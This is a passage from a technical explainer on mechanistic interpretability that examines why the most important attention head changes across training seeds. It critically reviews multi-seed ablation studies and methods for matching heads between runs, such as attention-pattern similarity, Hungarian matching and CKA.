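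2ν · √(2 · log(2H/δ) / n)

For sixteen heads and 95% confidence, this is about 7.2 × ν/√n. In the invented example, ν/√n is at least 0.03, the standard error of a single head's effect, so guaranteeing the order of two heads 0.02 apart would take over a hundred times as many inputs. The guarantee requires so many because it covers all sixteen heads at once and doesn't use pairing. A bootstrap of the paired differences will usually determine the order with far fewer inputs.

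### Why the top score is too high

The head with the largest measured effect is likely to have a positive sampling error, so its measured effect overstates its true effect on average, even if each head's measurement is unbiased. Suppose eight heads all have a true effect of 0.10, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest of the eight measurements will be about 0.143 on average, which is 43% too high.

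The bias is small when one head's effect is much larger than the others' and largest when many heads are nearly equal. Because of this bias, a researcher who picks the top head and measures it again on new inputs will probably find a smaller effect, even though the model is the same. As with a pair picked out of 120, estimating the effect on inputs that weren't used for the selection corrects this.

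### Recent work on variance in circuit discovery

Researchers seldom report this kind of uncertainty. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation (2025)* criticizes this omission in circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model that perform a task. It treats each part's importance as an average over all the inputs and experimental conditions the researcher could have used. An experiment can only estimate that average, so the circuit a search finds depends on the sample, the scoring method and the selection threshold as well as on the model.

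Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish resampling variance from rephrasing variance in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when the researcher draws a new batch from the same distribution. A bootstrap estimates this error, and they show that a better search method can substantially reduce it. Rephrasing variance is the change in the circuit when the prompts are worded differently. They attribute it to the model, which tends to use different circuits for different prompt templates, so a larger sample of the same template will not remove it. A ranking of heads from one template may therefore not hold for another.

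A third kind, sample-wise variance, occurs when a circuit matches the full model well on average but very badly on some individual inputs. Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because the worst scores often come from how the measure is defined.

### A different division of labour

Two runs can learn the same method but spread it over different numbers of heads. Suppose one model has a single previous-token head and three induction heads, any of which can do most of the copying. Removing one induction head has little effect because the others remain, but removing the previous-token head disables all three, so the strongest head is the previous-token head in the first layer. Another model has three interchangeable previous-token heads and one induction head, so its strongest head is the induction head in the second layer. Both models use the two-step mechanism from the "fern" example,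 but their strongest heads differ in number, layer and role.

Singh and colleagues' model had redundancy in both layers, which makes differences like this plausible. The symmetry between heads makes every numbering of the heads within a layer equally likely for a given arrangement, but it doesn't determine how often training produces each arrangement.

A retrained model may also learn a different algorithm. One candidate is a second route to induction, for which Olsson and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2, in which the earlier head passes on a position instead of a token's identity. If models from two seeds used different routes, their first-layer heads would do different jobs, and renumbering the heads could not make the models equivalent.

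Finding different circuits in two models does not establish that they use different algorithms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* changed only the token frequencies in the inputs and kept the task the same. Circuit discovery then returned circuits with different structures that implemented the same computation. If changing the inputs can have this effect, the lists of heads from two training seeds can also differ even if the algorithm is the same.

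But arbitrary numbering cannot account for all the differences between runs. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared up to 50 training runs of the same architecture, using a score that ignores a head's number within its layer, and still found unstable heads in the middle layers. The score compares attention patterns, though, so it doesn't measure whether those heads were important for any particular task.

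### How to tell the causes apart

| Cause | Same model, new inputs | Comparison between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numbering | The same head comes top again | The top heads are in the same layer and do the same job, and their numbers are spread evenly |
| Measurement error | Different heads come top in different samples | The leading heads are close together relative to the standard error |
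| Different division of labour | The same head comes top again | The models have the same jobs but different numbers of heads doing them, and removing every head with a given job does similar damage |
| Different algorithm | The same head comes top again | Removing every head with a given job badly damages one model but not another |

Measurement error is the easiest cause to check, because doing so takes only one trained model and more inputs. The other rows are hard to interpret until a researcher has ruled it out. The last row also needs care. Backup heads may compensate for the ablated ones, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the model uses another algorithm.

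Several causes can operate at once. In a standard transformer trained from independent initial weights, the numbering of heads within a layer is always arbitrary. In the invented table, this would fully explain the move from L1H3 to L1H6 if both were induction heads with stable leads. L0H2 is in a different layer, so the move there would need a near tie, a different division of labour or another algorithm. The table lists only the strongest head in each model, so to investigate these causes the researcher would have to go back to the effects of all sixteen heads.

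## What happened when the same small transformer was trained several times?

Few researchers have trained one small transformer from several seeds and then ablated heads in each copy. The most detailed attempt is the six-seed experiment in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, a May 2026 preprint by Yongzhong Xu. It identified different heads in each model, in the first layer for one seed and in the last three layers for the other five. A study of nine seeds of Pythia-14M also found that the leading head could be in either of two layers, but it identified that head by its attention and did not repeat its ablations on the nine models. Neither study reports ablating every head separately in every model, so they don't show how often the strongest head changed.

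### The secret-code task

Xu's model has 51 million parameters, with 128 attention heads spread evenly over eight layers, plus MLP layers. Xu trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, but about one training sequence in ten was a retrieval exercise instead of a story. Each exercise contains "The secret code is" and a codeword, then filler text, then the question "What is the secret code?" The correct next token is the codeword, which comes from a fixed list of 512.

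The main test has 2,000 exercises with a short gap between the codeword and the question. A harder test has longer gaps and distracting tokens. Guessing at random from the list would give an accuracy of 0.002.

### How the study picked its heads

Ablating all 128 heads one at a time would have been feasible in a model this small. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* instead chose its candidates by how each head's output changed during training. For each head at each checkpoint, the method has three steps:

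1. Run the 2,000 exercises and record the head's output, a vector of 32 numbers, at the position where the model has to give the code.
2. Stack these vectors into a table and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂, and so on. They measure how far the outputs extend along each of 32 perpendicular directions.
3. Convert the singular values into shares, pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ², and compute the participation ratio:

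PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

The ratio is 1 if all the outputs lie along one direction and 4 if they extend equally along four directions. In the seed-42 model, the ratio for L0H14 rose from 1.63 at step 400 to 24.40 at step 800, while the model was learning the task. Xu's explanation is that the head first attended to the same default position in every exercise, so its output hardly varied, and later attended to the codeword, so its output varied with the codeword.

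The study ranked heads by the difference between their highest and lowest ratios. It then chose these sets:

| Training seed | Heads picked |
|---|---|
| 42 | L0H3, L0H6, L0H14, L0H15 |
| 271 | L6H1, L6H10, L7H9, L7H15 |
| 149 | L6H2, L6H5, L6H6, L6H7, L7H13 |
| 256 | L5H10, L6H2, L6H4, L7H6, L7H13 |
| 123 | L5H5, L6H5, L6H11, L7H2, L7H4, L7H13 |
| 314 | L5H7, L5H14, L5H15, L7H0, L7H5 |

In seed 42, the four chosen heads stand out, with differences of 19.9 to 22.8, while the next head, L0H11, has 12.0. The choice is less clear in seeds 271 and 149, where the chosen heads have differences of 9 to 11, less than L0H11 has in seed 42. According to the paper, no layer-0 head in seed 271 exceeds 11, so some of them may have differences as large as those of the chosen heads. The absence of layer 0 from seed 271's set is therefore weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter for retrieval.

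### Four first-layer heads in seed 42

Xu then zeroed the chosen heads, separately and together. These are the results for seed 42 at step 4,000, on the main test and on ordinary stories:

| Heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Drop in accuracy | Loss on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 |
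| L0H15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 |
| L0H0, L0H1, L0H5 and L0H7 (control) | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 |
| A random set in layer 0 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.754 |
| All sixteen in layer 0 | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 |

The four heads matter for retrieval. Removing them lowers accuracy 97% as much as removing the whole layer, while removing four control heads doesn't lower it at all. The damage is also fairly specific to retrieval, because removing the four heads raises the loss on stories about as much as removing the four controls.

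Removing the four heads one at a time lowers accuracy by a total of 0.366, but removing them together lowers it by 0.692, nearly twice as much, which indicates redundancy. L0H15 has the largest individual effect, accounting for 0.247 of the 0.366. L0H3 looks irrelevant by itself, since removing it lowers accuracy no more than removing the random set does, but it may matter when the others are missing.

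The single-head ablations show only that removing any one of the four heads leaves much of the ability intact. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* concludes from them that no single head among the four is sufficient, but it reports no test of one head with the other three removed. It also gives no single-head results for the remaining 124 heads, so L0H15 is the strongest head tested but not necessarily the strongest in the model.

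Attention measurements help explain what the four heads do. Averaged over 200 exercises, L0H15 gave 26.8% of its attention to the codeword, L0H14 gave 22.8%, and L0H3 and L0H6 each gave about 14%. No other head in layer 0 gave more than 6.2%. The paper compares the four to induction heads, but heads in the first layer cannot use the two-step mechanism from the "fern" example. The four may instead have learned to recognise the 512 codewords directly. A head in layer 6 could also use the words before the codeword, such as "secret code is", so two heads that attend to the codeword may find it in different ways.

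### Removing one seed's heads from another seed's model

If the two models rely on different heads, removing seed 271's heads from the seed-42 model should do little harm, and the same should hold the other way round. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* tested both directions:

| Model and training step | Intact | Without seed 42's heads | Without seed 271's heads | Without random heads in layers 6 and 7 |
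|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 42, step 800 | 0.982 | 0.396 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Seed 42, step 4,000 | 0.843 | 0.151 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Seed 42, step 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.173 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Seed 271, step 2,000 | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.273 | 0.518 |

The prediction holds for the seed-42 model. Removing seed 271's heads barely lowers its accuracy, and even removing all 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 leaves an accuracy of 0.826 at step 4,000 and 0.941 at step 10,000.

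The seed-271 model behaves differently. Removing its own four heads lowers accuracy by 0.253, while removing the four layer-0 heads from seed 42 lowers it by 0.275. Xu concludes that both models use the same four layer-0 heads and that seed 271 also uses heads in layers 6 and 7.

The reported table doesn't support such a specific conclusion, because it has no matched layer-0 control for seed 271. The random heads came from layers 6 and 7, so they are a control only for the model's own heads. The layer-0 control from seed 42 can't replace the missing one, because layers 6 and 7 contribute almost nothing to retrieval in that model. In seed 271 they contribute a lot and may depend on the output of many layer-0 heads, so removing any four heads from layer 0 might disrupt retrieval.

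The same drop could also occur if seed 271 relied on a different group of layer-0 heads. Suppose it used four of the sixteen, and Xu removed four others chosen without regard to them. The two groups would have at least one head in common with probability

1 − (12 choose 4) / (16 choose 4) = 1 − 495/1,820 ≈ 0.73

Removing seed 42's heads would then probably damage retrieval in seed 271 even though the two models relied on different groups.

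If the initial weights were independent, the symmetry argument implies that every group of four heads was equally likely to take on the role, so the chance of both models using the same four was 1 in 1,820. Either something made the two models favour the same heads, or the ablation in seed 271 was not specific to those four.

To test whether the heads recur, one could remove every possible group of four heads from layer 0 of the seed-271 model, since there are only 1,820. The heads do recur if removing L0H3, L0H6, L0H14 and L0H15 lowers accuracy far more than removing nearly any other group, but not if removing many of the groups lowers it by about 0.27.

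Xu removed each seed's heads from every seed's model and showed the results in a grid. According to the figure's caption, removing another seed's heads had no effect. But the table shows that in seed 271's model, removing seed 42's heads did slightly more damage than removing the model's own. The paper's text agrees with the table, so the caption is wrong about at least that case.

It is also unclear how the two groups of heads in seed 271 work together. Their separate effects sum to 0.528, slightly more than the model's entire accuracy, so their joint effect can't equal the sum. The heads in layers 6 and 7 may use information from layer 0. Removing both groups together, or removing one while freezing the attention of the other, would help test this, but the paper reports neither.

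The models were also at different stages of training. The seed-271 results come from step 2,000, when the model got about half the exercises right, while all three checkpoints for seed 42 had much higher accuracy. The seed-271 model may rely on different heads later in training. A fair comparison would test both models at the same steps, and perhaps also at similar accuracies.

This also affects the paper's claim that seed 271's wider set of heads helps it generalise. The evidence is that seed 271 reached an accuracy of 0.66 on the harder test, compared with 0.33 for seed 42. But the paper's ablation table gives seed 42 an accuracy of 0.939 on that test at step 800 and 0.221 at step 4,000. Which model scores higher therefore depends on when in training they are tested. Even a stable difference between two models would be weak evidence that the wider set of heads caused it.

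### What did the seed control?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* says that the six models had the same architecture, hyperparameters and task but different random seeds. It does not say whether the seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training data, or both.

An earlier paper on the same architecture and task, *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026), compared several optimisers using "identical data, initialization (seed 42)". The seed apparently fixed the initial weights, but Xu doesn't say whether it also fixed the order of the stories or the choice of exercises.

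The seed-42 and seed-271 models may have come from different sets of runs, so their training setups may also have differed in something besides the seed. In the earlier paper's main run with seed 42, accuracy on the harder test peaked at about 0.78. A separate set of runs, which varied one optimiser setting, included a model that peaked at 0.939, the same figure the later paper gives for seed 42 at step 800. The later paper also gives two accuracies for seed 42 on the main test at that step, about 0.5 in the text and 0.982 in the ablation table. One explanation is that Xu took results from more than one run with seed 42.

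Comparing the models' initial weights would show whether they started from the same point, and publishing the random-number settings would show what else the seed controlled. Two runs can behave similarly overall during training and still use different heads for retrieval. In Xu's earlier paper, a single direction accounted for 79.1% of the weights' measured movement from their starting point with seed 42 and 79.3% with seed 271, but this measure summarises all the weights and does not show which heads perform retrieval.

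### Do the other seeds share heads?

Some head numbers recur among the five seeds with heads in the last three layers. L7H13 appears in three of the six sets, those for seeds 123, 149 and 256. Seed 149 also shares L6H2 with seed 256 and L6H5 with seed 123, but seeds 123 and 256 share no other head. The recurrence of L7H13 might seem to suggest that this head's position suits the task.

Chance can explain the overlaps. Suppose that each model keeps the same number of chosen heads in each layer, but their numbers within the layer are random. Seed 149 has four heads in layer 6 and one in layer 7, while seed 256 has two in each of these layers. They share exactly one head in layer 6 with probability 0.40 and two with probability 0.05. They share a head in layer 7 with probability 2/16, or 0.125. The probability of sharing two or more heads in total is therefore

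0.05 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.10

By chance, one in ten pairs with this arrangement would overlap at least as much as seeds 149 and 256 do, and the five seeds form ten pairs. Given the actual number of heads in each layer, the total expected by chance across those pairs is 5.1 overlaps, and the observed total is five.

The recurrence of L7H13 is not surprising either, because the probability that at least one head from layers 5 to 7 would appear in three or more of the five sets is over one in three. Five models are too few to rule out a slight preference for some heads, but these overlaps are not evidence of one.

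The overlap between the sets of heads provides weak evidence about the initial weights. If all five models had started from the same weights, and those weights favoured particular heads, the sets should overlap more than chance predicts. The actual overlap is what we would expect from independent initial weights. If the initial weights were independent, seed 271 is more likely to be sensitive to the loss of many groups of layer-0 heads than to have happened to use the same four as seed 42.

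All 29 entries in the six sets are in layer 0 or layers 5 to 7, a pattern that random numbering within a layer cannot explain. The selection method picks heads whose outputs become more varied, so it may miss heads in the middle layers that help in another way. But if the pattern is real, this architecture has at least two places where retrieval heads tend to form, and the seed influences which of them a model uses.

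### Word-sense heads in nine seeds of Pythia-14M

In *Start Making Sense(s)* (November 2025), Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Their smallest model, Pythia-14M, has six layers with four heads each. They examined the main release and nine versions trained from other seeds.

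Rivière and Trott measured how well a model separates word senses by comparing its vectors with human judgments. For each of 504 pairs of sentences, people had rated how closely related the two uses of an ambiguous noun were. Rivière and Trott calculated the distance between the model's vectors for the noun in the two sentences, then tested how much of the variation in the ratings this distance explained. Distances from the main Pythia-14M model explained only 15% of the variation, while those from the best larger model explained about 60%.

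To find the heads involved, the study measured each head's attention from the noun to the word that settles its meaning, such as "marinated". In the main Pythia-14M model, L2H1 had the highest average, 0.76. (This label counts layers and heads from zero; the study counts from one and calls it head 2 in layer 3.) Attention from L2H1 and L2H0 to these words rose during training at about the same time as the model got better at separating the noun's senses.

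L2H1 had attended strongly to the right word largely because that word came just before the target. When Rivière and Trott inserted words to make phrases like "friendly sort of lamb", L2H1 mostly attended to "of", much as a previous-token head would. L2H0 still attended to "friendly". Neither head's attention carried over well to sentences in which a verb settled the meaning.

The researchers then ablated these two heads in the main model at many points in training by setting their query and key matrices to zero. The heads could no longer select tokens by content, but their outputs were not zeroed, so this ablation was milder than those in the secret-code model. The other two heads in the layer served as controls. Over the course of training, ablating the target heads preserved about 21 percentage points less of the intact model's performance than ablating the controls did.

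Ablating L2H0 did more harm early in training, and ablating L2H1 did more harm later. The more important of the two heads can therefore change within a single run, which is another reason to compare seeds at the same stage of training.

Rivière and Trott repeated the performance and attention measurements for the nine other seeds at all 154 checkpoints. Across seeds, performance changed sharply at similar points, and attention to the word that settles the meaning changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 143,000.

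A second test gave similar timing. It compared the probability of a phrase in normal order, such as "wooden beam", with its probability in reverse order, "beam wooden". Performance on this test changed sharply around steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 in the nine models and closely tracked how well they separated word senses.

The timing may be less similar across runs than it looks. Pythia's saved checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this part of training, so if one model changed at step 1,100 and another at step 1,900, the measurements would not show the difference. The runs also shared their hyperparameters, which may explain why the models changed at similar times.

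The location of the leading head, the one that attended most to the relevant word, varied more. It was in the third layer in about half of the seeds and in the fourth in the others. This is still a narrow range for a six-layer model. If the head were equally likely to appear in any layer, the chance of all nine seeds falling in the same two layers would be less than one in a thousand.

The result has several possible explanations. The same role may form in either layer, or the heads in the two layers may find the relevant word in different ways. Some models may also have strong candidate heads in both layers, so that a small difference in attention determines which one ranks first. Rivière and Trott conclude that different mechanisms may support the same ability in different seeds, but attention measurements alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

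Their report covers ablations only for the main releases of Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. For the nine other seeds, it doesn't show that the most attentive head is necessary or has the largest ablation effect. This matters because a head can score highly in these sentences simply by attending to the previous word, as L2H1's behaviour shows. Pythia-14M has only 24 heads, so ablating each one in all ten models would take 240 tests per checkpoint.

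The study also attributes the differences between seeds to the initial weights, assuming that every run saw the data in the same order. But the nine extra runs come from the PolyPythias, in which the data order varied too, and that could have moved the leading head from one layer to the other.

### Other experiments that repeat training

A personal project, *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers*, comes closer to testing which single head matters most. It reports that small transformers repeatedly learned a similar sequence of retrieval steps, but did not always use the same heads for them. The most stable role, retrieving the answer and writing it to the residual stream, was in layer 2, but ablating a head in layer 1 usually had the largest effect at the end of training. A follow-up, *From Retrieval Motifs To SGD Circuit Selection*, reports that the exact heads and when they formed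 varied between seeds and training curricula.

Singh and colleagues also found that an induction role recurred across their five seeds, but they pooled the heads instead of naming the strongest one in each model. Very few studies have ablated toy models across multiple seeds, and those studies differ in how they choose heads, what they remove and what they report.

An experiment on a much larger model shows that the leading head can change even when the heads' weights stay the same. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took six layers from Google's Gemma 4 31B language model and froze their weights. Small trainable layers before and after them converted non-text inputs and outputs, such as strings of bits. Only these outer layers were trained, so each head kept its original weights in every run.

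In one trained version, L27H2 was the most important of the 192 heads for a memory task, and removing it raised the error rate by 0.097. In another test, removing L27H2 together with three other leading heads raised the error rate from 0.05 to 0.07. Bektursun concludes that retrained versions do the task in equivalent ways with different subsets of heads, and calls the identity of the top head "checkpoint-specific".

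One head's importance did recur across training seeds in a robotics task that used a single frozen layer. Removing L26H28 lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0% over 30 trials, while removing a control head lowered it to 46.7%. The drop from removing L26H28 was 3.2 times as large in that first result, but only 1.82 times as large on average across five seeds. In the one trained version where Bektursun tested all 32 heads in the layer, L26H28 ranked fourth.

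## How can heads from different training runs be matched?

Head numbers are arbitrary, so if L1H3 is the strongest head in one model, its counterpart in a retrained model could have any number in that layer. To find the counterpart, a researcher needs to compare something that has the same meaning in both models. Attention weights meet this requirement because, given the same prompt, the share of attention that position 7 gives to position 3 means the same thing in each model. Residual-stream vectors don't, because each run develops its own directions for storing information.

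Bali, Stanley and colleagues used attention weights to compare more than 1,200 trained models in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (preprint February 2026, later presented at ICML).

### Matching by attention pattern

One trained model serves as the anchor, and the method looks for each of its heads in the other runs.

1. Give the anchor and another run the same prompt p. Write Aᵢ(p) for the attention pattern of head i in the anchor and Bⱼ(p) for that of head j in the same layer of the other run. Flatten each pattern into one long list of numbers and compute their cosine similarity:

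   sᵢⱼ(p) = Aᵢ(p) · Bⱼ(p) / (‖Aᵢ(p)‖ × ‖Bⱼ(p)‖)

2. Average over all P prompts:

   sᵢⱼ = (1/P) · Σₚ sᵢⱼ(p)

3. Keep the best match in the layer:

   mᵢ = maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

4. Repeat this for each of the other N − 1 runs and average the results:

   Sᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₙ mᵢ⁽ⁿ⁾

The result Sᵢ is the head's stability. Attention weights are never negative, so Sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. A head scores close to 1 if every other run has a head with nearly the same pattern in the same layer. A middling score is harder to interpret, since a stability of 0.70 could mean that every other run has a match of about 0.70, or that half of them have a perfect match and the other half have one of only 0.40.

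### When two heads claim the same partner

The third step lets several heads choose the same partner. In this invented example, run A has two previous-token heads, H0 and H1, while run B has only one:

| | Run B, H0 | Run B, H1 | Run B, H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, H0 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Run A, H1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Run A, H2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

H0 and H1 in run A are both matched to H0 in run B, leaving H1 in run B unmatched. The best matches for run A's three heads are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, which average 0.88. This score depends on which run is the anchor. If run B is the anchor instead, its heads' best matches are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.80, and the average falls to 0.73.

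One-to-one matching gives every head a different partner and picks the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs each head with the head of the same number, for a total of 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.80 = 2.15 and an average of 0.72. H1 in run A now gets a poor partner, which shows that run B has no second previous-token head. But matching run B's H0 to H1 instead of H0 lowers the total only to 2.05, so a small change in the similarities could change which of run A's two heads appears to be missing from run B.

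There are only six pairings to try with three heads, but 40,320 with eight. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) uses it to pair heads and notes that the algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of heads.

Bali and colleagues say that their best-match score makes Hungarian matching unnecessary because it doesn't depend on how the heads are ordered. They are right about the ordering, but the two methods answer different questions. Best match shows whether a head's pattern recurs somewhere in the layer, but not whether the runs have the same number of heads with that pattern. It would therefore miss the difference if one model had three previous-token heads and another had one.

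In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) faced the same choice with image networks. They trained four networks from different initial weights and matched their units both by best match and one-to-one. Best match always gives a total similarity at least as high, because it lets several units share a partner. The two methods agreed for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a job that another does with five, so one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated unit. *Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (2023) also warns that a one-to-one alignment between two models' heads may not exist, and it allows a head in one model to correspond to a mixture of several heads in the other.

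### Fifty runs of each small model

The 2026 comparison covered 26 architectures. Twenty-four of them combined a depth of two, four or eight layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP layers, and with either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. AdamW also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay). Bali and colleagues trained each of the 24 fifty times on two billion tokens. They also trained GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, on nine billion tokens, five times with each optimiser. They computed the stability scores on 100 short prompts written by ChatGPT.

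In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer, dropped to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In models with eight and twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through.

Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly, and Bali and colleagues attributed the increase to the larger pool of candidates. Most heads' best matches were still at the same depth. This is evidence against the idea that middle-layer heads look unstable only because their counterparts are in another layer. In the image networks, too, matches were better in the first and last convolutional layers than in between. Li and colleagues found this pattern with both best-match and one-to-one matching, so best-match matching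 alone probably doesn't cause it.

Eight of the 26 architectures, accounting for 400 trained models, have only two layers. Two of the eight are attention-only with eight heads per layer, the same shape as the sixteen-head example used here. Two-layer models have no middle layers, and they are the exception to the finding that the least stable layer comes after the most stable one. The large mid-depth instability therefore applies to deeper models and doesn't explain why the strongest head changes in a two-layer model.

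High stability in a two-layer model would fit the view that retraining mostly renumbers the heads, but it wouldn't show that the same kind of head is strongest each time. Two runs can contain the same attention patterns and still rely on them to different degrees. Bali and colleagues ablated heads only in the anchor, but they published the weights of every run. Ablating each of the sixteen heads in fifty two-layer models would take just 800 tests.

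### Prompt length, weight size and the optimiser

Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of token interactions in longer text, but part of the fall comes from the measure itself. Position 1 can attend only to itself, and position 2 only to positions 1 and 2, so in a short prompt even very different heads must share much of their attention pattern.

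A head that always attends to the first token and a previous-token head attend identically only at positions 1 and 2, so the cosine similarity of their attention patterns on a prompt of T tokens is 2/T. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens has a similarity of √((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) / T) to either one.

| Tokens in prompt | First-token head and previous-token head | Even head and either of the others |
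|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Two identical heads score 1 at every prompt length, so a head with a true counterpart keeps its high score as prompts get longer. The score of a head without one falls, because short prompts had inflated it. On this reading, longer prompts make it easier to see which heads had no counterpart, rather than making heads less stable.

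Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.22 to −0.96 in the four-layer models and from −0.03 to −0.84 in the eight-layer models, and was −0.51 and −0.82 in the two versions of GPT-2 small. The two-layer models had correlations of exactly −1 in seven architectures and +1 in the eighth, but a straight line always fits two points perfectly, so these figures show only that the layer with larger query weights was the less stable one in seven of the eight. The four-layer correlations also rest on only four points each.

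Large query weights can lower the cosine similarity between two heads. If the key weights stay the same, doubling the query weights doubles every attention score, and softmax then concentrates the attention on fewer tokens. Two heads that slightly prefer different tokens have a high cosine similarity when their attention is diffuse but a low one when it is concentrated. The norm of the query weights is an imperfect measure of this concentration, because doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the head's attention unchanged.

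The team tried AdamW because of the link to weight size. It clearly raised stability in the deeper models with MLP layers and in all the attention-only models, including those with two layers. The gain was small in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. AdamW hardly changed perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss.

In the models with up to eight layers, the listed training settings for Adam and AdamW differ only in weight decay, so the gain can be attributed to weight decay. The GPT-2 small runs also differ in learning rate, which was 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the gain there. Weight decay may help by making separate runs learn more similar heads, or by making attention more diffuse and therefore easier to match.

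### How well do unrelated heads match?

Taking the best of several candidates inflates the similarity score, just as picking the strongest head inflates its measured effect. If similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best of eight will average about 0.64 and the best of sixteen about 0.68. Bali and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8, and having more candidates may be one reason.

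Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) corrected for this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, which compared neurons across five training seeds. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They then used a random matrix to mix the other model's neurons together, found the highest correlation again, and subtracted this baseline from the first value. Mixing removes whatever is special about individual neurons but keeps the number of candidates the same. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

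The stability scores for attention heads have no such baseline. Random mixing wouldn't work for attention patterns, because it would produce negative attention weights. One alternative is to compare the anchor's pattern on one prompt with the other run's pattern on a different prompt of the same length. Any similarity between them comes from attention that doesn't depend on the text. Correcting for this similarity would lower the score of a real previous-token head too much, because its whole pattern is independent of the text, but it would show how much of a layer's score comes from such patterns.

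The most common habit is attending to the first token. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found such heads in every family of models they examined, down to Pythia-14M. In their own ten-layer models, about 18% of heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. Suppose that two heads each give it 80%, and that one gives the remaining 20% to "drum" and the other gives it to "salt". For that position, their cosine similarity is

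0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

This is close to a perfect match, although the two heads attend to different words. Gu and colleagues also found that the first token in Llama 3 8B has unusually small value vectors, so most of the information the heads move may come from the 20% of their attention on which they differ rather than the 80% on which they agree.

Induction heads are probably hard to match using text with no repetition. Such text has no earlier copy of the current token for them to find, so they are inactive and can resemble inactive heads of any kind. Prompts such as the repeated random blocks are better for matching induction heads because those heads are active on them.

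First-token attention could also account for a little of the AdamW gain. Gu and colleagues found that it rose from 15.2% of heads without weight decay to 18.2% at the strength Bali and colleagues used. That increase is too small to explain a large gain on its own. First-token attention was also less common at lower learning rates, which could affect the comparison in GPT-2 small.

Stability also depends on how varied the heads within a layer are. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer and found that heads in the middle layers differed the most from one another. If all the heads in the first layer have similar patterns, any of them will match any other, and a stability near 1.0 is easy to reach. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore reflect greater variety there rather than less agreement between runs.

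### The residual stream

To compare residual streams, Bali and colleagues used a measure that doesn't require the two models to share directions, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each model, it builds a table of how similar the residual-stream vectors are to one another across the inputs. After centring the tables K and L of the two models, it computes

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Rotating all of one model's vectors leaves their similarities to one another unchanged, and so leaves CKA unchanged.

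Streams measured this way were consistently more stable than the heads that write to them, and the choice of optimiser made no major difference. That would make sense if the runs divide similar work differently among their heads, because the stream receives only the sum of their outputs. But the heads were scored by the cosine similarity of their attention patterns and the streams by CKA, which compares relations between vectors. The two scores are on different scales, so a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily mean closer agreement than a cosine of 0.8. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would allow a fairer comparison.

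### Do unstable heads matter more?

Bali and colleagues also zero-ablated each head in the anchor and measured the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they then correlated the heads' stability with these increases. The correlations were small and noisy, but tended to become more negative in later layers. A negative correlation means that removing the less stable heads in a layer tends to raise perplexity more.

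*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* concludes in its abstract that unstable heads in deeper layers matter more than their peers in the same layer. The paper's summary on the ICML page limits this to some deeper layers. The results section also claims that unstable heads matter much more in later layers than in earlier ones. The correlations can't support that claim, because a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effects. For example, a layer can have a strong correlation even if every ablation in it is harmless.

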